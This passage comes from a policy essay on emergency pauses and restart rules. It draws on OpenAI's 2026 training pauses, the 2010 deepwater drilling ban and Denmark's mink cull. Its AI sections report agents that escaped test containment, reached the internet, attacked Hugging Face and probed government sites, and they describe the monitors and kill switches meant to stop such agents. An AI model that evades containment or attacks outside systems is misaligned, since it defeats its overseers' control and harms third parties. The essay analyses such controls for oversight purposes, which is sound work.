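This order was much broader than the 2014 pause. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, and its list of worrying outcomes included resistance to treatment and changes in which species a microbe can infect, if the consequences for society could be significant. The NIH gave researchers until the end of June to report projects that might qualify. According to press reports that July, the agency flagged about 40 projects, including studies of tuberculosis. Tuberculosis has killed far more people than any laboratory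 accident, and its resistance to drugs is one of the main reasons to study it.

The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. The order set no consequence for missing it, and because the suspension was to last until officials finished the policy, their delay prolonged it, as had also happened in 2017.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's pauses were much shorter and self-imposed. In July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped its most advanced models from doing research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

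A second worry arose on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many jobs involving Astra or hacking research remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

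By then OpenAI had isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It had also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Safety research jobs moved to the new systems first. Fortune (2026) also describes a rule that staff must pause a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

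OpenAI acknowledged the "great cost and delays" of its pause but gave no figure. Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

### The pause in September

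On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the rule announced a month earlier, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner unless they had shown that the alert was false.

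OpenAI responded by pausing training, testing and any use of tools for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two restart conditions from the company's incident report. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to look for others by attacking the repaired system. These conditions were better than those of the virology pause because the people doing the work could meet them. But they did not specify how many attacks the system had to withstand, or for how long. OpenAI was vaguer still in a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

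Work resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers so that a single failure would no longer let a model out. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run instead.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the most detailed account of the new arrangements. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job should stop automatically.

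A central system can also stop any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it does so within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that model output also stops if the system itself breaks down. The switch acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. This is a real improvement on September, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide. If staff had spent most of those two and a half hours deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time.

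### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI dates the pause from September 20. But its incident report says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon reported that this decision came hours after other disclosures on September 25. Some of the company's most capable models may therefore have kept training for up to five days after the escape. If so, the full pause lasted about six days instead of eleven.

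The public also learned late that OpenAI's pause had ended. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's announcement on October 23, about three weeks after work had resumed. Anyone who thought the restart was premature could not object beforehand.

People outside OpenAI cannot see which models it counted as its most capable, whether all the covered work stopped, or how hard its testers tried to break the repaired system. They also cannot time a stop themselves. They can read OpenAI's standards, but those are hard to apply from outside. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that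 the risk is acceptable, as something to build towards. An outsider would need to read the documents for the October restart to judge how close they came to a full safety case.

It is equally hard to know who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Those leaders are also responsible for keeping up with rivals, which gives them a reason to restart early, whereas a government official who fears blame has a reason to wait. This difference may help explain why the virology pause lasted more than three years and OpenAI's at most eleven days, though the virology reviewers also had a much larger question to settle.

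Secrecy about such systems is partly justified, because a full description of the barriers would help attackers. But outsiders can inspect them in confidence. 日本時事新聞 notes that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research produced independent reports on the July attack. A restart could require the same kind of inspection.

### Writing a restart procedure

Suppose a regulator has paused the training of a model that got past its network barrier. The order could include the following terms.

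| Element | Hypothetical wording |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The head of the regulator decides, after a written opinion from an outside assessor |
| Test | The company explains the failure, and an outside team attacks the repaired barrier for two weeks without getting through |
| Partial reopening | Training without tools may resume after three days; training with tools resumes at a tenth of its former scale once the company passes the test |
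| Exemptions | Work needed to find or repair the fault may continue in isolation, and the regulator publishes a weekly list of it |
| Deadline | The regulator decides by day 21 and gives reasons |

Naming a decision-maker keeps several bodies from each waiting for another to act. It doesn't remove the fear of blame, which a named official may feel more strongly than committee members would. Requiring reasons for every extension helps a little, especially if the official must state what would be lost by pausing for another week.

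The two weeks in the test are not arbitrary. Let p be the chance that a serious fault remains, q the chance that a week of attacks would find it, L the loss it would cause after a restart, and C the cost of another week's pause. If the company can repair any fault the team finds, another week is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C

Suppose p starts at 20%, q is 60%, L is $500 million and C is $20 million. Each week without a successful attack makes a remaining fault less likely.

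| Weeks without a successful attack | Chance that a fault remains | Value of another week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $60 million |
| 1 | 9% | $27 million |
| 2 | 4% | $12 million |

After two weeks, another week of pause would cost more than it is worth, so the company should restart. If the loss would be $50 billion, the pause should last seven weeks by the same reasoning. Doing this calculation in advance prevents the company from arguing for an early restart when money runs short and the regulator from repeatedly extending the pause.

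The test is unreliable if the attackers share a blind spot. If half of all possible faults are of a kind that this team would never find, the chance that one remains after two weeks is about 13% rather than 4%. A third week with the same people would hardly reduce it, so the regulator should bring in a different team. A test can also be modelled too closely on the last failure. When OpenAI paused internal use of another model earlier in 2026, it turned the model's misbehaviour into new tests, which is sensible but won't reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no model has shown yet.

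Partial reopening lets people recover most of the benefits early and shows how the safeguards perform in practice. OpenAI did this in the summer when it reviewed its jobs one by one and used small training runs to decide whether to begin a large one. However, small runs may go well only because the model needs more training to acquire the troublesome ability, so each increase in scale needs its own check. Reopening can also stall halfway if the most valuable work resumes and nobody has much reason to press for the rest.

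A pause needs exemptions for safety work because stopping people from studying a fault also stops them from repairing it. The MERS researchers waited about two months for theirs, which would be far too slow for a pause that is supposed to last three weeks. The order should therefore list the obvious exemptions from the start.

However, a general exemption for anything called safety research would be a mistake. OpenAI's agents escaped in July during a test of their hacking abilities, the kind of work such an exemption would allow. Companies would also have an incentive to describe ordinary development as safety work. The regulator should ask what could go wrong in each exempt project and how well the company has isolated it, regardless of its purpose.

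The rules need to say what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If training stays paused, the regulator loses nothing by being late, as in virology. If training resumes automatically, a company could end the pause by being slow to hand over evidence. One solution is to let the pause lapse when the regulator is late, but not to count time spent waiting for the company's documents. For a danger that could kill many people, it is safer to keep the riskiest work paused and send the decision at once to a second body, with a few days to make it.

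## Reviewing decisions and paying for mistakes

Restart conditions don't help when a stop should never have been ordered or should have covered much less. A quick review can release the people a mistaken order has stopped. A slow review comes too late for them, but it can still correct the rule, and officials may take more care if they expect one. The 2010 American ban on deepwater drilling came before a judge in less than four weeks, while the inquiry report on Denmark's 2020 cull of farmed mink came almost 20 months after the cull.

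### The ban on deepwater drilling

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order halted work on 33 wells and blocked new permits, but wells already producing oil could keep operating.

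Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued on June 7, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban on June 22. American judges can't overturn an agency's decision just because they disagree with it, but the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and its decision. In *Order and Reasons* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found no such connection. Salazar's safety report treated deep water as anything over 1,000 feet, yet the ban began at 500 feet, a depth the report never mentioned. The report also didn't analyse the danger at the other 33 wells, and there was no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

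The report also claimed that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. The draft they saw proposed a pause only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and five of the seven said publicly that they disagreed with the blanket ban.

Feldman asked whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, thought the comparison favoured the government, because it could reasonably ground every 747 after a crash until it knew the cause. Regulators did much the same with the 737 MAX in 2019. But his argument works only if the rigs share a weakness, as aircraft of the same model may.

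Salazar made that case in a second order on July 12. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) gives three reasons for a general halt. First, nobody yet knew why the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, had failed. Only a few companies made these devices, mostly from standard components, and new tests had found faults in the ones on BP's relief wells. Second, the industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater blowout, and BP had been trying to stop this one for more than 80 days. Third, the spill was using so much of the available clean-up equipment that there might not be enough for another spill.

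These reasons answer much of Feldman's objection. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of 29 deepwater rigs, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspections. Checking rigs one at a time against inadequate rules would not have made them safe. The third reason applied even to a well-run rig, but it was the most temporary, since BP stopped the leak three days after the second order.

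The new order defined its scope by blowout preventer type instead of water depth. In it, Salazar explained why he had rejected three alternatives, set November 30 as the end date, and told officials to gather evidence that might justify lifting the ban sooner. In practice, the new order stopped the same drilling as the first. The appeals court's later judgment, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), calls the two orders the same "in scope and substance".

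Hornbeck's victory therefore freed almost no companies from the ban. Salazar had announced on the day of the ruling that a new ban was coming, so companies had little reason to pay to restart work. Feldman later held the government in contempt and awarded about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2013 because Feldman had prohibited the government from enforcing the first order, but not from issuing another. A law on AI stop orders could close this gap by sending any replacement order straight back to the same reviewer.

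The lawsuit at least produced a better-reasoned order, though some lawyers thought even that was unnecessary. Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, argued that the courts were wrong about the first ban and that the second should survive in any case.

Salazar lifted the ban on October 12, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* cites new safety rules, better equipment for containing a blowout, and the return of clean-up crews after BP permanently sealed the well on September 19. Before drilling, each company had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that it was following the rules.

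### Predicted and measured job losses

The Interior Department first estimated that the deepwater drilling ban could temporarily eliminate 23,000 jobs. The economist Joseph Mason put the loss at 19,536. By September, several federal agencies had enough data to check these estimates and published *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). They found that the number of rig workers had fallen by about 2,000. Including suppliers and local businesses, they estimated a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Mason's figure is 63 to 144 percent higher than that, not 40 to 60 percent higher, as the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010) states.

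The difference arises mainly because earlier forecasts assumed companies would dismiss all their idle workers, but most kept them. Employers therefore bore some of the cost. The figure of 8,000 to 12,000 is also partly a forecast, because the agencies calculated it by applying a multiplier to an expected $1.8 billion fall in drilling companies' spending.

Direct counts were lower still. Only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits for job losses they attributed to the ban, and employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July. But self-employed people could not claim benefits, and the clean-up had created jobs that hid some of the losses. As IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records, Louisiana officials fairly complained that the government should have done this analysis before the ban.

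The threshold formula gives a rough idea of whether the ban was worth its cost. Suppose the ban cost $1.8 billion and another spill would have done $50 billion of damage. The ban was then worth its cost only if it prevented a spill that had at least a 3.6% chance of happening. Salazar's memorandum says deepwater drilling began in earnest in the late 1990s, and one disaster in about twelve years suggests a chance of about 4% in any six months. But one disaster is a very weak basis for a rate, and a pause prevents spills only if drilling is safer afterwards. On these figures, the ban's expected benefit was close to its cost, and a narrower ban that gave most of the same protection would have been better.

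### Denmark's mink cull

The coronavirus reached Danish mink farms in June 2020 and spread from the mink back to people. The authorities killed the mink on infected and nearby farms, but the infection kept spreading. Then Denmark's infectious disease institute reported on a mink variant called Cluster 5. In early laboratory tests, antibodies from people who had recovered from COVID-19 seemed to work less well against it, so the vaccines that were about to arrive might also be less effective.

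On the evening of November 3, ministers decided to kill every mink in the country, including healthy breeding animals. They also approved a "speed bonus" for owners who acted quickly, according to *Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen* (Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard, 2022), a legal assessment of the affair. The decision was rushed. Officials sent out revised papers as late as 21:24 that night, according to *Granskningskommissionen om sagen om aflivning af mink Beretning* (Minkkommissionen, 2022), the report of an inquiry appointed by parliament.

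Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the cull the next day, but the government had no legal authority to extend it to healthy mink across the whole country. According to The Local (2022), the inquiry found that the food minister, Mogens Jensen, learned this on November 5. The order stayed in place, and on November 6 the food agency wrote to mink farmers and the national police issued an "action card" for officers dealing with them. Jensen resigned two weeks after the decision. The Independent reported that Parliament passed the necessary law more than a month after the cull began, by which time the farms were almost empty.

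The inquiry concluded in June 2022 that Frederiksen's office had grossly misled farmers and the public and had given authorities "clearly illegal instructions". It also found that Frederiksen had not known the order was illegal, according to The Copenhagen Post's *PM's conduct was "grossly misleading and clearly illegal"*. Frederiksen apologised for the mistakes but stood by the cull. It had killed more than 15 million mink, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022). Parliament reprimanded Frederiksen but did not begin an impeachment. The affair helped bring about an early election that November, and Frederiksen remained prime minister.

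Whether the cull was a good idea is a separate question from whether the government had the authority to order it. Only 12 people were known to have caught Cluster 5, and by November 19 the health ministry thought the variant had very probably died out, with no case found since September. Critics concluded that the fear that it would weaken vaccines was unfounded. The cull's defenders also argued that, even without Cluster 5, millions of animals in crowded sheds could keep infecting people and produce other variants. The institute had warned that this could force new restrictions on everyone. It was also reasonable to worry more generally that a variant could weaken vaccines. Omicron later evaded much of their protection, although there is no sign that it came from mink farms.

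Ministers should have compared the national cull with the local culls they were already carrying out. In an invented example, an outbreak would do $100 billion of damage. Local culls would cost $1 billion and prevent 80% of it, and a national cull would cost $3 billion and prevent 95%. The extra $2 billion for the national cull would prevent another 15% of the damage, so it is worth spending only if the outbreak is at least 13% likely. Comparing the national cull with doing nothing would put that threshold at 3.2%.

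But if local culls prevent only 40% of the damage, the extension is worthwhile at 3.6%. The decision therefore depended heavily on whether local culls were failing, and there was evidence that they were. A government could have gathered more evidence while continuing local culls, but that would have risked more infections.

In January 2021 the government and other parties agreed on compensation of up to about 19 billion kroner (about $3 billion). Later estimates were higher, and economists disputed how to value farmers' lost income.

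### Review while the order stands

Suspending every order until a court has ruled would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. A reviewer should be able to leave the order in force and decide within days. In the earlier example of expiry dates, a mistaken full stop wasted $20 million a day, and lifting a necessary one did $50 million of net harm a day. If q is the chance that the order is justified, it should stay in force during the review when

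q × 50 > (1 − q) × 20

which means that q must be above about 29%.

Irreversible measures should be reviewed before they are carried out. Danish officials could have kept killing infected herds while a judge spent two or three days checking the order to kill healthy ones, and the judge would almost certainly have noticed that the order had no legal authority. An AI regulator should likewise have a judge check an order to delete a model's files before issuing it, since suspending the model can contain the danger in the meantime.

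Some stops escape review because nobody issues an order. Drilling companies stayed idle after Feldman's ruling because they knew a new ban was coming. Perez reports that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed, under protest, its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. Officials should have to record these requests and give reasons, so that reviewers can examine them as they would an order.

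### What standard, and whose evidence?

A reviewer who asks only whether officials acted in good faith will approve nearly everything, while one who decides the whole question from scratch may replace expert judgment with a guess. Feldman's test falls between these approaches and has the advantage of limiting review to the reasons and evidence that officials had when they acted. But an agency that fails the test can pass on its second attempt by writing a better explanation for the same measure.

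Critics thought Feldman had still been too strict. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objects that the ruling did not recognise the emergency. This is overstated, since Feldman called the spill an unprecedented disaster. Its complaint that he gave little weight to Congress's wish to suspend drilling when the environment was in danger is more convincing. Salazar argued that the relevant law did not even require him to weigh the ban's economic cost.

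For an AI stop order, the standard could become stricter over time. In the first few days, officials would have to show a plausible danger and explain how the order's scope fits it. To keep the order in place, they would have to show that no narrower measure would give similar protection at a lower cost. The British judges in the Belmarsh case applied this stricter kind of test, which officials would find harder to meet just by improving their paperwork.

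Neither standard works if the reviewer can't see the evidence. Perez reports that when Anthropic contested the June 2026 order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Britain partly solves this problem in security cases by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the affected person, but usually can't discuss the evidence with that person.

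That limit is especially harmful in AI cases, because the provider may be the only one who can explain a test result or repair the fault. Officials could give the provider's security-cleared engineers the prompts and outputs while still withholding the name of an informant or the target of an attack.

### Who should pay

Compensation spreads the cost of protecting the public, which would otherwise fall on those restricted by an emergency order. It can also make review easier. Feldman blocked the drilling ban partly because the plaintiffs' losses would be hard to repair with money later. If the law guaranteed payment for losses caused by a mistaken order, a reviewer could more safely leave the order in force until the evidence was clear.

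The effect on officials depends on whose budget pays. Let b be the share of the prevented harm that an agency counts as its own success, and k the share of the order's cost that it bears. It will act when p × b × e × L > k × C, so its own threshold is

p > (k / b) × C / (eL)

This is the right threshold only if k equals b. In the earlier example, a $200 million order could prevent $25 billion of damage, so it was worthwhile if the chance of that damage was above 0.8%. If the agency gets little credit for disasters that never happen, and b is 10%, then 0.8% is the right threshold only if k is also 10%.

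| Share of the cost the agency bears | Probability at which it acts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 8% |

An agency that pays almost none of the compensation will stop systems far too readily, while one that pays all of it will give up a 5% chance of preventing $25 billion of damage, worth $1.25 billion on average, to save $200 million. Nobody can measure b precisely, but the calculation supports paying most compensation from a central fund and charging the agency a modest share.

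The law could instead make the agency pay only when a reviewer finds that the order was unreasonable on the evidence at the time. Officials who followed the evidence would then have less to fear from a false alarm. The central fund could still pay the people harmed by the false alarm.

Providers respond to compensation too. Suppose a stop would cost a provider $50 million, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of one from 30% to 5%. The safeguard would save the provider $12.5 million on average, so it is worth buying. If the government refunds half the loss, the saving falls to $6.25 million, and the provider has no financial reason to buy it. A provider whose carelessness caused the stop should therefore usually receive nothing.

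A provider that expects to be ordered to stop without compensation has a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Animal disease programmes have the same problem, because a farmer who gets nothing for sick animals may hide them. One answer is to pay part of the loss if the provider reported the fault promptly and had taken reasonable precautions. Users who had no control over the fault have a stronger claim, but if there are millions of small losses, it may make sense to pay only for large, documented ones, such as a hospital's bill for extra staff.

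Denmark's speed bonus rewarded farmers for complying quickly, so a farmer who waited to find out whether the order was legal risked losing money. An emergency payment should never depend on the recipient giving up the chance of a review.

Governments seldom compensate people harmed by their failure to act. An agency that pays for false alarms but not for missed emergencies has an incentive to do nothing. The agency should therefore pay only a small share of the compensation, and people who warned of a danger should be able to request a review if the agency refuses to act. Environmental groups could defend the drilling ban in court only because the order already existed.

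### A checklist for past measures

A reviewer can use the following questions to judge an emergency measure on what officials knew, without relying on how things turned out.

| Question | Drilling ban | Mink cull |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence:** How likely and how serious was the danger on the evidence available at the time? | Clear evidence that a blowout could be catastrophic; little about the other rigs until July | Good evidence that mink infected people; only early tests on the threat to vaccines |
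| **Alternatives:** Did officials compare narrower measures? | Not visibly in May; they rejected three options with reasons in July | Local culls were already under way; officials weighed the costs and benefits poorly |
| **Scope:** Did the measure match the danger? | Broader than the experts' draft, but production continued | Every mink, including healthy breeding animals |
| **Length:** Could it end when the danger did? | Yes; it ended seven weeks early | No for the animals; the later law's ban on keeping mink was temporary |
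| **Displaced harm:** Where did the activity go? | Rigs could have moved abroad, but nearly all stayed | Farms abroad could raise more mink, with the same risk of infection |
| **Records:** Can a reviewer reconstruct the decision? | A misleading claim of peer review in May; a much fuller file in July | Many papers survive, but officials continued after learning that they lacked authority |

The answers support a short general halt to drilling in May 2010, but the first order did not justify one lasting six months. The second order was much better justified but still open to dispute. In Denmark, the evidence supported killing infected herds quickly. It might also have supported the national cull if local culls could not control the infection, but ministers needed to establish that and obtain legal authority before destroying healthy animals.

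Reviewers should ask similar questions of officials who did not act. In March 2010, a month before the explosion, BP reported that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day. By July 5, its skimmers had averaged fewer than 900 barrels a day. Those reviewing the drilling ban should also ask whether anyone had tested BP's claim before the spill, and what regulators could have required if they had known it was wrong.
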